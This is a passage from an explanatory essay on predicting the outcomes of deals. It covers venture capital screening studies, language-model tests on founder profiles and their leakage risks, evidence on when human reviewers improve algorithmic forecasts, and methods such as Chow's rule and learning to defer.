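Jang and Kaplan had records that the other studies lacked. A Chicago venture capital firm gave them its files on 8,815 deals it considered between 2015 and 2021, including the assessments it made at the time. The firm scored 366 of these startups in detail and invested in 114. Jang and Kaplan then looked up how much venture capital each startup had raised by March 2024. The table leaves out startups the firm rejected because of their location.

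| Venture capital raised | Not scored | Scored but not funded | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $1 million | 24% | 61% | 88% |
| At least $10 million | 7% | 15% | 32% |
| At least $25 million | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| At least $50 million | 1% | 2% | 4% |

The firm clearly had some ability to pick startups that would raise more money. Those it funded were more than four times as likely to raise at least $10 million as those it hadn't scored. Its own money explains little of this, because its typical investment was about $100,000. But two-thirds of the startups it funded raised less than $10 million. The share that raised at least $50 million didn't differ by a statistically reliable amount between the startups it funded and those it scored and rejected. Only about nine scored startups raised that much, so even a large difference would have been hard to detect.

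The firm gave each startup four scores, which covered the team, the market, the product and the prospects for further funding or a sale. Jang and Kaplan compared these with later results, allowing for differences in industry and timing:

- The team score was related to raising at least $1 million, but not to raising larger amounts.
- The product score was related to raising at least $10 million and at least $25 million.
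- The market score was related to raising at least $50 million.

These relationships were weak. The correlation between the product score and raising at least $25 million was 0.10, so the score explained about 1% of the variance. The result for the market score is especially fragile because it depends on those nine or so startups. Comparing four scores with several funding levels would also produce some relationships by chance.

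The team score strongly influenced the firm's choices, so Jang and Kaplan conclude that the firm probably gave the team too much weight. This agrees with Davenport's findings and with those of Lyonnet and Stern, though both studies are open to objections. But the firm scored only startups that had passed a first look, and a startup with a weak team may have needed other strengths to get that far. That selection could make the team seem less important than it is.

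Startups in the top two-fifths for both market and product did slightly better than the ones the firm chose, at every level from $10 million up. Choosing startups by this simple rule might therefore have matched or beaten the firm's overall judgement. But Jang and Kaplan tried several combinations on the same startups, so the rule would need testing on new ones.

### Why the definition of success matters

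Large funding rounds are an imperfect measure of success for investors. By the end of 2022, 63 of the firm's investments had raised less than $10 million. On average they were worth 2.5 times the money invested, but the median was 1.0. The average was higher because one startup, which had raised less than $1 million, sold for almost 70 times the firm's investment. Without it, the average would have been about 1.4.

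A model trained on later funding would classify that startup as a failure, while one trained on acquisitions would classify it as a success. But the acquisition model would give the same label to a struggling company sold for less than its investors had put in, so Bissoto avoided using acquisitions as the main measure.

The targets also differ greatly in how often they occur.

| Outcome | Group | Share with that outcome |
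|---|---|---|
| Operating at age five | French companies founded in 2010 | 66% |
| Revenue in the top 5% | French companies founded in 2010 | 5% |
| Sold or taken public | French companies founded in 2010 | 0.3% |
| Later taken public | American financing rounds | 7% |
| Return above 50 times the money | Venture investments, under the power law fitted earlier | 0.5% |

The share of startups that went public is much higher in the American data because every startup there had already raised money and because successful startups raise money several times. Among 1,000 venture investments, hundreds would fail, but only about five would return more than 50 times the money invested. A model therefore needs far less data to learn what commonly precedes failure than to learn what distinguishes a fifty-fold return from a threefold one.

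A model that predicts survival should rank a company with steady customers and modest plans above one that will probably fail but could become enormous. An investor who needs a fifty-fold return may prefer the riskier company. Better predictions of survival won't help that investor choose between risky startups unless the features that predict survival also predict the size of the success.

In the French study, the model's choices failed less often than the investors' own but included fewer exits, and they rarely involved new ideas. Bonelli found much the same among investors who had adopted data tools. The two studies disagree mostly about whether such choices are better, which depends on whether the goal is revenue or rare major success.

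The disagreement between Bonelli and Bissoto is harder to explain, because both count going public as a success. But Bissoto tested which startups a model would have chosen from past records, while Bonelli studied what investors actually chose. Investors might have trained their models to predict survival, ignored high scores for unfamiliar startups, or lost good deals to competitors. Neither Bissoto nor Lyonnet and Stern had investors' actual returns, so we can't tell from their results whether a model would find the fifty-fold returns.

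### Language models that judge founders

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained on huge amounts of text, so they might recognise promising features that occur too rarely in a table of past deals for a statistical model to learn from. *Policy Induction* (2025) gives a language model written rules for judging founders, and the model revises them after seeing examples with known outcomes. Investors can read and change the rules.

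The paper's test sets each contained 40 successes and 2,000 failures, so a founder picked at random had about a 2% chance of being a success. The model's average precision was 17.2%, or 8.8 times chance, and it found 16.3% of the successes. Its accuracy was 96.1%, lower than the 98.0% from predicting failure every time, but accuracy is a poor measure of a model's usefulness when the outcome is rare.

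These figures imply that the model correctly flagged six or seven successes and wrongly flagged about 46 failures in an average test set. Combining the flags from all the test sets would give a precision of about 12%, or roughly six times chance. The reported average precision is higher, presumably because each test set counts equally and the model was more precise on those where it flagged fewer founders.

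Precision ranged from 6.8% to 30.8% across the test sets. Some of this variation is chance, because the model flags only about 50 founders in each set, and three more or fewer successes among them would change precision by six percentage points. An investor using the model on a single set of 2,000 founders could easily get half the average precision or nearly double it. The model would also miss about 33 of the set's 40 successes, though many of those misses may be unavoidable.

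*VCBench* (2025) compares language models on the same 9,000 founder profiles. The most precise of nine models achieved more than six times the base rate of 1.9%, compared with 2.9 times for leading venture capital firms. The comparison favours the models because they can flag any founder in the dataset, whereas an investor has to find founders and can fund only those who accept its terms.

### Famous successes in the training data

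Leakage can also affect tests of language models on past startups. In these tests, a researcher gives the model a founder's profile from before the outcome and has it predict whether the company will succeed. If the model's training text includes later news about the company, the model can identify the founder and reproduce the reported result. Removing the outcome from the profile doesn't prevent this.

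Leakage makes forecasts look better than they are, especially for extreme outcomes, because people write far more about famous successes than about small companies that closed. Imagine a model that cannot judge founders but recognises five of the 40 successes in a test set like those above. It flags those five and another 30 founders at random. On average, between five and six of its 35 flags will be successes, a precision of about 16%, or eight times chance. A similar result in a real test is evidence of skill only if the model couldn't have recognised the founders.

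*VCBench* tries to prevent this by removing identifying details from founders' profiles while keeping features that may help predict success. A profile might say that a founder studied at a highly ranked university and spent several years at a large technology company, without naming either. In tests, this reduced the risk of identification by more than 90%.

If anonymising reduced the number of recognised founders in the example from five to an average of 0.5, the unskilled model's precision would fall to about 3.5%, less than twice the chance rate. Precision six times the chance rate would then be much harder to explain by leakage. In practice, anonymising may work less well for the most famous founders, whose successes matter most to the test, because they often have the most distinctive careers.

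Hiding names doesn't remove everything a language model learned from later events. A model trained on recent text has information about which industries grew quickly after 2010, which an investor at the time lacked. It could use this to favour a 2010 founder working on smartphone apps, even without identifying the founder. Anonymising can also remove legitimate information, such as the exact company where a founder learned the business, so a model might do somewhat better with full profiles even without leakage.

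A safer test is to record forecasts for new startups and wait for the results. Lyonnet and Stern report an average of 6.6 years between a startup's first major funding round and its exit, so a test that began in 2026 would produce many of its results in the 2030s.

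## Whether people judge unusual deals better

A firm that doubts a model's forecast for a deal can have a person review it. The review will improve the forecast only if the reviewer notices important facts that the model lacks and gives them the right weight. Suppose a model gives a sale a 40% chance, and the reviewer learns that the client is short of cash, which lowers the true chance to 35%. If the reviewer cuts the forecast to 5%, it will be further from the true chance than the model's forecast was, even though the client's cash shortage was relevant.

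### The broken-leg argument

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known case for human review in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In his example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the forecaster then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible forecaster would override the formula. The formula may be as good as its data allow, but broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them.

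The example is persuasive partly because a broken leg is a clear fact. Grove and Meehl pointed out in 1996 that anyone can verify it, that it almost always keeps people at home, and that its effect doesn't depend on the professor's age or tastes. A client's bankruptcy filing comes close to meeting these conditions, but a hesitant tone on the phone does not.

A forecaster who knows about the professor's broken leg has an advantage because the records don't include it. The professor's recorded features still look ordinary, and a missing fact like this can turn up in the most ordinary-looking deal. When a firm bids for its first satellite contract, the deal is unusual, but the reviewer may have no more information than the model and just as few precedents. The reviewer might still do better by reasoning about how the satellite business works, but that advantage would come from better judgement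 rather than private information, and showing that it exists would take separate evidence.

Another psychologist, Gordon Allport, had gone further in 1942, arguing that a group's rate doesn't give the chance for any one member. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance, because that person is certain either to reoffend or not to. His argument would hold for someone who knew every cause, but a reviewer who knows only a few still needs the 80% as a starting point.

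Meehl thought that people see broken legs too often. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that when clinicians can override a formula, their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. This can happen even when false exceptions are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 deals involve a hidden fact that makes the model's yes-or-no forecast wrong, and that the model is right about 90% of the rest. A reviewer catches 15 of the 20 but also reverses the forecast for 5% of the other 980 deals, or 49. About 44 of those 49 forecasts were right, so the reviewer corrects 20 forecasts and spoils 44. The reviewer would improve the model's accuracy only by reversing the forecast for fewer than 2% of the ordinary deals.

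The review would pay for itself despite lowering accuracy if each hidden fact the reviewer caught saved more than about 2.6 times what a mistaken reversal cost. That is plausible when the hidden facts lead to very large losses.

By 1954, researchers had done about 20 studies comparing statistical predictions with clinicians' judgements, and the statistical predictions were at least as accurate in every one. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combines 136 studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Grove and Meehl suspected that clinicians did better in those few studies because of chance and because they had more data than the formula.

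These results are a strong reason not to assume that experts judge the same facts better than a formula does. They are much weaker evidence about unusual deals, because the studies compared average accuracy over all cases. Most of the studies also tested people against a formula, whereas a reviewer at a firm would normally see the model's score first.

### Facts missing from the model's data

The best test of whether people have useful private information comes from trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and waits for payment. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 suppliers on the same credit platform. The platform's neural network scored each supplier's customers and recommended how much credit to give them. In December 2018, a random half of the suppliers got an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended amounts.

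The other half could still depart from the recommendations, and suppliers had departed from them by 62% on average before the experiment. But many suppliers needed the platform's report to get a loan approved, and the slider let them change the report itself. The experiment therefore compared suppliers who had more discretion with suppliers who had less, rather than people with a machine.

Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more for suppliers with the slider. Their customers' credit scores from a separate agency also improved by two to three points more on a 100-point scale. The gains came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. The two groups of suppliers did about equally well with public companies and with private companies that had accounts.

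One would expect this if the suppliers had information about obscure customers that the model lacked. Suppliers were also more likely to have written comments about the customers whose credit differed most from the recommendation. One such customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been generous with its terms. Financial statements don't contain that kind of information, just as the mortgage records that investors received didn't include job security.

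Suppliers changed the same customer's credit by very different amounts, which Costello and colleagues take as a sign that the suppliers weren't reacting to public facts. Guesswork would produce the same disagreement, so the improvement in payments is stronger evidence. The researchers also didn't register the customer groups before the experiment, followed the loans for only two months, and couldn't observe whether suppliers with the slider monitored customers differently. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

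*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses loan officers' notes to examine what people learn. It covers 18,490 small business loans that a Chinese online lender approved in 2024. An AI model with more than 20,000 variables recommended whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. A loan officer then interviewed the applicant for about half an hour and made the final decision. The researchers estimated what each loan would have earned on the model's terms and compared this with what it actually earned.

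Officers' results relative to the model's were better by about 0.9% of the amount lent when their notes said that relatives had offered to support the borrower. They were also better when the notes explained a lawsuit. One borrower with a pending lawsuit, for example, turned out to be the plaintiff. This is close to a real broken leg, since the officer could verify it and it changed the meaning of a recorded fact.

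These are correlations, and an officer might write longer or more hopeful notes about applicants who had already made a good impression. Still, both lending studies suggest that people sometimes have useful facts that the model lacks.

### Changes made without good reason

If reviewers changed forecasts only when they knew something important, most of their changes would help. Company sales forecasts are a good place to check this because planners often adjust them. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 product demand forecasts from four companies, where software made the first forecast and planners could change it. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), an article for practitioners about the same research, reports that planners changed 75% of the forecasts.

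Planners' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Downward changes were much more likely to help than upward ones. Planners also moved forecasts in the wrong direction more often when raising them, which suggests optimism.

Moving a forecast toward the actual result reduces the error unless the change is more than twice the gap between the two. Small changes in the right direction therefore nearly always help, so planners whose small changes made accuracy worse must often have moved the forecast the wrong way. They probably had no real information and were fiddling with the numbers.

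Planners may have made large changes only when they had a specific reason, such as a coming promotion. That fits the broken-leg argument, but it could also mean that the software lacked information the company could easily have provided. If nobody enters promotions into the system, a planner who corrects for them will look valuable, but entering the promotions might be the better fix.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found a similar problem at 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. After the firms began testing, new workers stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still hire a lower-rated applicant when a higher-rated one was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more of these exceptions hired workers who left sooner.

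If managers had made exceptions mostly because they had good private information, the results should have shown the opposite pattern. The results show that managers who often overrule a test don't necessarily know more, though some exceptions may have been right, and managers care about more than how long workers stay.

### Giving a fact the right weight

A person's changes can contain real information and still make forecasts worse. Let g be the gap between the outcome and the model's forecast, and let a be the person's adjustment. After the adjustment, the remaining gap is g − a, so the change in average squared error is

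E[(g − a)²] − E[g²] = E[a²] − 2E[ag]

Now define

b = E[ag] / E[a²]

Here b is the slope of the line through zero that best predicts the gap from the adjustment. If b is positive, the adjustments contain useful information. But they reduce the error only if b is above one half, and they are the right size on average only if b is 1.

Suppose a sales manager's adjustments are typically $40,000 and b is 0.3. Accepting them in full raises the mean squared error by 640 million, while applying 30% of each adjustment lowers it by 144 million. The manager has useful information but overreacts to it. A firm that only compared the forecasts before and after the manager's changes would wrongly conclude that the manager had nothing to contribute.

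Reviewers can differ widely in how well they overrule an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release a defendant before trial. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Most were no better than random. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to react less to highly salient events, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

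The records don't show what detained defendants would have done if released, so the estimates depend on how the researchers handled selective labels. If the estimates are right, a firm can't assume that all human reviewers have the same effect, and averaging over them could hide a few who are worth listening to.

Loan officers also seem to have trouble using facts that the model already has. Miao Liu (2022) compared officers' decisions on more than 30,000 loans at a Chinese small business lender with a machine learning benchmark. The officers could see applicants' accounts and personal details and could learn more by phone. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the model did better, partly because the officers used fewer of the recorded facts, tended to assume straight-line relationships and emphasised salient signals. The Chicago investor in Jang and Kaplan's data, who probably gave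 founding teams too much weight, may have made a similar mistake.

These studies suggest that people contribute mostly by finding unrecorded facts rather than by judging recorded ones better. A firm could test this by having reviewers forecast some deals from the recorded fields alone and others after a call with the client. If reviewers beat the model only after a call, the firm should value the call and be wary of reviewers' opinions about the recorded fields.

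### How reviewers create large losses

At the Chinese lender, officers' decisions earned more than the model's terms would have on 52% of loans, but on average they earned less, by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The median difference was close to zero, and a few large shortfalls account for the lower average. In the worst 1% of cases, the officer's decision earned less than the model's terms would have by at least 27% of the amount lent, while in the best 1% it earned more by at least 11%.

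The officers approved larger loans at lower interest rates, averaging 161,846 yuan at 14.5%, while the model's recommendations averaged 126,947 yuan at 18.2%. Suppose the model recommends lending 100,000 yuan for a year at 18%, and an officer lends 160,000 at 14.5%. If the borrower repays, the officer's loan earns 5,200 yuan more than the model's (23,200 versus 18,000). If the borrower pays no interest and half the principal is lost, the officer's loan loses 30,000 yuan more (80,000 versus 50,000). Ignoring other costs, the officer's loan is the better choice only if the chance of such a default is below about 15%.

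An officer can therefore improve the typical result while making the worst results much worse. Lending more to everyone would do this, even without bad judgement about any particular borrower. Chen and colleagues found that differences in loan size explained far more of the variation in relative profit than differences in interest rate did.

The estimates may still be unfair to the officers. The model had recommended refusing 61% of the approved loans, but the researchers assumed it would have made those loans on the terms it suggested. They got similar results for the officers' strengths and weaknesses after changing the assumed interest rate for these loans. A more serious gap is that the data include only approved loans. If an officer spotted a fraud and refused an application that the model had recommended approving, the prevented loss isn't in the data. So the study can't show whether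 human review reduced the lender's worst losses overall.

Some of the officers' mistakes came from their incentives. An officer's result relative to the model was worse by about 1% of the amount lent when the officer and the borrower came from the same hometown. It was also worse when the officer had fallen behind colleagues in the number of loans approved. After the lender began counting defaults in officers' evaluations in July 2024, hometown ties no longer had a statistically reliable effect, but the pressure to keep up with colleagues still did.

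An apparent error may also reflect a goal that the model wasn't given. In the trade credit experiment, suppliers with the slider had worse payment results from customers that many suppliers were competing for, but their total orders grew by 68% more than other suppliers' orders. The order data didn't identify individual customers, so it's unclear whether the riskier credit won those orders. If it did, the suppliers accepted more risk to sell more, while the model had been trained only to predict late payment.

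### Combining people with AI

Giving a reviewer the model's score may lead to worse judgments than using only the better of the two. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 separate results. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

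Combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was more accurate. Combinations also did worse on tasks that involved choosing between options, as most deal decisions do, than on tasks that involved creating something.

The meta-analysis doesn't rule out human review where a model has the better overall record, because the model may still do worse than people on, say, 5% of deals. The pattern in its results suggests that combining human and model judgments could help on those deals. But it compares whole experiments, so it doesn't establish that this works for a small group of deals within one firm. The firm would also need evidence that its reviewers are better on those deals, which the model's overall accuracy doesn't provide.

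The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's AI models, and many took place outside ordinary workplaces. A more recent field experiment suggests that the instructions reviewers get also matter. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports Tian Lu's finding that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically.

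This result is compatible with Dawes, Faust and Meehl's concern that people overrule formulas too often, because an officer can examine a recommendation and still accept it. The experiment only compares two ways of using AI. A lender would also need to compare both with the model alone to learn whether either is worth the officers' time.

### Tests on difficult and unfamiliar deals

In car loans, people's performance got worse on difficult cases while an algorithm's held up, which weakens the argument for sending unusual deals to people. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) used a randomised experiment to compare loans underwritten by people with loans underwritten by an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

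Human underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters did much worse, while the algorithm's performance stayed fairly stable. A lender that sent its difficult loans to people would therefore have gotten worse forecasts than if it had used the algorithm.

But difficult loans aren't necessarily unusual. A large lender may have records of thousands of risky borrowers with complicated loans, and an algorithm can learn from those. The gap was also wider where underwriters had more reason to approve a loan against the lender's interests, so part of it may have come from incentives rather than skill.

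The Chinese lender's officers had similar difficulties. Their results relative to the model worsened by about 1.4% of the amount lent when the borrower also owed money elsewhere, and by about 0.7% when the officer had little experience with the borrower's industry. An industry that is new to one officer may be common in the lender's data, so this isn't a proper test on unusual deals either. But it does show that people don't necessarily handle unfamiliar cases well.

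Other evidence is more favourable to human judgement. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cao and others in which share analysts' forecasts were a useful extra input for an AI model, especially for companies with more intangible assets, more volatile earnings or a higher risk of financial distress. Such companies are harder to value from their accounts, so an analyst who knows the business may have more to add.

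The table shows how close each field study comes to testing unusual deals.

| Study | Nearest thing to an unusual deal | Result for those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Private customers with no social media accounts | More human discretion helped |
| Costello and colleagues | Customers new to the supplier | Discretion helped, but not reliably more than with older customers |
| Jansen and colleagues | Riskier, more complex car loans | People did worse than the algorithm |
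| Chen and colleagues | Industries unfamiliar to the loan officer | Officers did worse relative to the model |
| Fildes and colleagues | Forecasts that planners changed a lot | The changes tended to help |
| Hoffman and colleagues | None, only exceptions in general | Managers who made more exceptions had worse hires |
| Angelova and colleagues | None, only overrides in general | Most judges did worse than the algorithm |

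None of these studies measured how far each case was from the model's training data. Private customers without social media accounts may be common in that data, even though little is known about each one. The new customers are a better example of cases far from the training data, because the model had few past transactions for them. Suppliers told the researchers that they investigate new customers carefully, which would give the suppliers more private information about the customers for whom the model has less information.

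In a direct test, a firm would identify unusual deals before their outcomes are known and randomly assign each to the model alone or to a person who can see the model's score. Most firms don't have enough unusual deals for this. If human review cut the default rate from 20% to 10%, a lender would need about 200 unusual loans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an effect on very large losses would take many more.

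Until someone runs such a test, the case for having a person review unusual deals depends on whether the reviewer can learn something new. The evidence from trade credit favours a review when little is known about a customer who is willing to talk. But if a deal is merely complicated and all the facts are already on file, the evidence from car loans gives no reason to expect a person to do better than the model.

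### Models that read the notes

A model that reads emails, contracts and call notes could use many facts that were once available only to people. Costello and colleagues suggest that models have already begun to use such sources, because suppliers' discretion didn't help with private customers that had social media accounts. But these customers may differ in other ways, such as having more records of every kind. The experiment didn't vary the model's access to social media, so it can't show that online posts made the difference.

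The Chinese lender's more modern model uses language models and image recognition to analyse some of its information, but interviews by the lender's officers still seemed to add something. That isn't surprising, because each interview took place after the model had made its recommendation, so the model couldn't have used the answers.

Once an officer has written the answer down, a later model can use it. About 8% of the approved loans, or roughly 1,400, had notes about family support, which is enough for a model to learn how such support relates to repayment. For rarer facts, a language model's general training might help. It could distinguish a borrower who is suing a customer from one whose creditors are suing, even if the lender's records contain few such cases. This is plausible, but the lending studies don't test it.

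Training on notes also has risks. The Chinese lender's officers wrote their comments when approving loans, so the notes contain their opinions as well as facts. A model trained on them could learn to repeat the officers' mistakes, and it would have no notes on refused applicants. People may also change what they write once they know their notes feed a model. A salesperson whose bonus depends on the forecast could describe every client as enthusiastic, and the word would soon have little predictive value.

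## How to divide deals between the model and a reviewer

A firm has to choose which deals to review before it knows how they will end. It can choose those with unusual features, a wide range of predicted outcomes or a large amount of money at stake. These criteria would all miss the borrower mentioned earlier who falls ill after taking out a standard loan, so the lender has to cover such losses through its reserves and interest rates.

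### When a review is worth its cost

Let v be the amount at stake in a deal. If the firm acts on the model's score alone, it expects to lose a share e_M of that amount through wrong decisions. A review costs c and changes the share to e_R. The expected cost is v × e_M without the review and v × e_R + c with it, so the firm should refer the deal if

v × (e_M − e_R) > c

Suppose a review costs $2,000 and reduces the expected loss by 3% of the deal's value. It would save $1,500 on a $50,000 deal, which is less than it costs, and $60,000 on a $2 million deal. The sales team with five deals of $2 million and 95 deals of $50,000 would spend $10,000 to save $300,000 by reviewing the large ones. Reviewing the small ones as well would add a net loss of $47,500.

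A large deal isn't always worth reviewing, because the reduction in error varies too.

| Deal value | Expected reduction in error | Gain before the $2,000 cost | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 3 points | $1,500 | No |
| $50,000 | 10 points | $5,000 | Yes |
| $2 million | 3 points | $60,000 | Yes |
| $2 million | 0.05 points | $1,000 | No |
| $2 million | −1 point | −$20,000 | No |

In the last row, the reviewer makes worse decisions than the model, so the damage grows with the size of the deal. The row above it could describe a deal whose result depends on events that haven't happened yet. The forecast may be very uncertain, but a reviewer can't remove that uncertainty. The range of predicted outcomes may be just as wide for a first contract with a new kind of client, but there the cause is too little data, and a phone call might help. A review is also useless if nothing the reviewer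 could plausibly learn would change the decision.

When reviewers are short of time, the firm should compare reviews by their gain per hour. A ten-hour review that gains $60,000 should wait if the reviewer could spend those hours on ten other reviews that gain $12,000 each.

### Chow's rule

The simplest referral method uses only the model's probability. C. K. Chow developed it in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes it as the rule with the lowest expected cost when every referral costs the same. Let a wrong decision cost 1 and a referral cost c. If a deal has probability p of closing, the better of the two automatic decisions is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The firm should refer the deal if that probability exceeds c, which happens when p is between c and 1 − c.

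With c = 0.2, the model decides deals scored below 20% or above 80%, and a person decides the rest. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same action. The scores therefore need to be accurate mainly around the two thresholds. If they are badly wrong there, the rule works poorly, according to research by Fumera and colleagues that *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) summarises.

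Suppose a bank loses $40,000 when it accepts a loan that defaults and $5,000 when it refuses one that the borrower would have repaid, and a review costs $500. If reviewers never made mistakes, the bank should refer every loan with a default probability between 1.25% and 90%. But if a review removed only a tenth of the expected cost of mistakes, no loan would be worth referring, because the cheaper of accepting or refusing automatically has an expected cost of at most about $4,440, and a tenth of that is less than $500.

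### The risk-coverage curve

A firm can use past deals to measure how much a model's performance improves without its least certain forecasts. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases left to the model and risk as the model's average error on those cases. The risk-coverage curve plots risk at each level of coverage.

Suppose a model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 deals, but only 28 of the 700 it is most confident about. If it decides only those 700 (70% coverage), its error rate, or risk, falls from 10% to 4%. The model is wrong about 72 of the other 300, or 24%, so referring them to reviewers reduces total mistakes only if the reviewers are wrong about less than 24% of them. The risk-coverage curve doesn't show whether they are, because it leaves out the deals that the model refers.

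It can also hide what happens to small groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, chosen because models tend to learn misleading shortcuts from them. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients.

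Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but it rose less, or fell, in the groups where the shortcut failed. On sentence pairs, when the model decided only the half of cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% on the second-worst group and from 65% to 75% on the worst, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. On celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell.

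Accuracy can fall like this when a model is more confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers. Suppose the model judges 60 of 100 government contracts correctly, and is confident in 20 of those 60 judgments and in 30 of its 40 mistakes. If the firm refers every contract the model is unsure about, the model decides the remaining 50 and gets only 40% of them right. The other 50 go to reviewers, although the model had already judged 40 of them correctly.

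Jones and colleagues found that the problem shrank considerably when they trained models to be about equally accurate on every group, but this requires knowing the groups during training. A firm can at least plot a separate curve for each kind of deal with enough records.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule doesn't allow for reviewers who are better at some deals than at others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed a method called learning to defer, in which training takes the reviewer's mistakes into account. The model either predicts an outcome or passes the case on, and the reviewer decides the cases it passes on. Training minimises

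Σ [(1 − sᵢ) × (model's loss on case i) + sᵢ × (reviewer's loss on case i)]

where sᵢ is 1 if the model passes case i on and 0 if it doesn't. If the reviewer's loss is the same in every case, the method is equivalent to charging a fixed cost per referral. Otherwise, the model should keep some cases it is unsure about because the reviewer would do even worse. Madras and colleagues give the example of a doctor who is worse than the model at recognising melanomas that lack pigment.

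In one experiment on predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend, the reviewer was a second model given an extra fact. Its error rate was 24%, compared with 29% for the first model. The reviewer's decisions about younger defendants were then reversed 30% of the time, which made it less accurate overall than the first model. After training, the deferring model passed fewer younger defendants to the reviewer, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the reviewer or an ordinary model alone.

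This shows that the method can adapt to a reviewer's weaknesses, but the reviewer received an extra fact of a kind that real reviewers rarely learn. It was whether the defendant had reoffended violently, which revealed the answer for violent reoffenders.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derived the best rule for referring cases to a reviewer when all mistakes are equally bad. The model should refer a case when the reviewer's chance of being right about it is at least as high as the model's highest probability for any outcome. If the model gives a deal a 70% chance of closing and the reviewer is right about 80% of such deals, a referral raises the chance of a correct decision by ten percentage points. If reviews cost money, that gain has to be worth more than the review costs.

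The method trains the model with "defer" as an extra possible answer alongside "win" and "loss". For each past deal, the actual outcome counts as a correct answer, and so does "defer" if the reviewer judged that deal correctly. Training the predictions and the referral decisions together lets a simple model specialise in the deals that the reviewer finds hard. If the firm trained the model first and chose the referrals afterwards, the model might use its limited flexibility to fit deals that the reviewer was going to handle.

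Rare deals are hard to assign mainly because records of the reviewer's decisions on them are as scarce as records of their outcomes. If a reviewer was right about 15 of 20 government contracts, the estimated accuracy is 75% with a standard error of about 10 points. That is too uncertain to establish that the reviewer is better than a model that is right 65% of the time. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes a related problem when there are several reviewers. Standard methods tend to send most cases to a few dominant reviewers, so a specialist in an uncommon type of deal may get too little work.

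Reviewers' workload also matters. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) estimated each fraud analyst's chance of error, then assigned cases to minimise the total cost without exceeding anyone's capacity. This reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average compared with simpler methods. But the analysts were simulated, as they often are in this field. *FiFAR* (2023), whose dataset contains 50 simulated analysts, explains that large records of human decisions are hard to get.

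Simulated analysts don't get tired unless someone programs them to, but a real reviewer who is accurate with five files a day may be less accurate with 50. Reviewers may also copy the model's score instead of checking it. If they did so half the time, the three-point reduction in the earlier example would become 1.5 points, and the smallest deal worth reviewing would rise from about $67,000 to $133,000. Having reviewers write down their own estimate before they see the score may help prevent this.

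### Detecting unusual deals

Novelty detection measures how far a new deal is from the training data. One method puts all the features on comparable scales and calculates the new deal's distance from the nearest training deals. It then calculates the same distance for past deals kept out of training and flags the new deal if its distance exceeds, say, 99% of theirs. In the earlier example of six contracts with clients of 25 to 100 staff, a client with 400 staff would stand out.

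At that threshold, about 1% of ordinary deals also get flagged. If a firm has 10,000 ordinary deals and 20 unusual ones, reviewers can expect about 100 false alarms and at most 20 useful referrals. They may be able to dismiss most of the false alarms quickly, which would make the screening practical.

False alarms become more common when a firm gets new clients. *CCD* (2026) tested 14 detectors on tables whose rows belonged to different groups. Thirteen rated ordinary rows from new groups as more unusual than those from familiar groups. As a result, the detectors became worse at telling ordinary rows from rows of a truly unknown class, and their AUC fell by up to 20.3 points. Similarly, a detector might flag a standard order just because it comes from a new client.

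Low confidence isn't a reliable sign of unfamiliarity either. On three datasets, pretrained tabular models were more confident about rows that were further from their examples. A rule that referred only low-confidence cases to a reviewer would have left many of those rows to the model. *CCD* combines the models' confidence with a separate measure of unusualness, because the two fail on different cases.

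Even a perfect novelty detector would have passed the subprime mortgages described earlier, since their recorded features weren't unusual.

### Conformal prediction intervals

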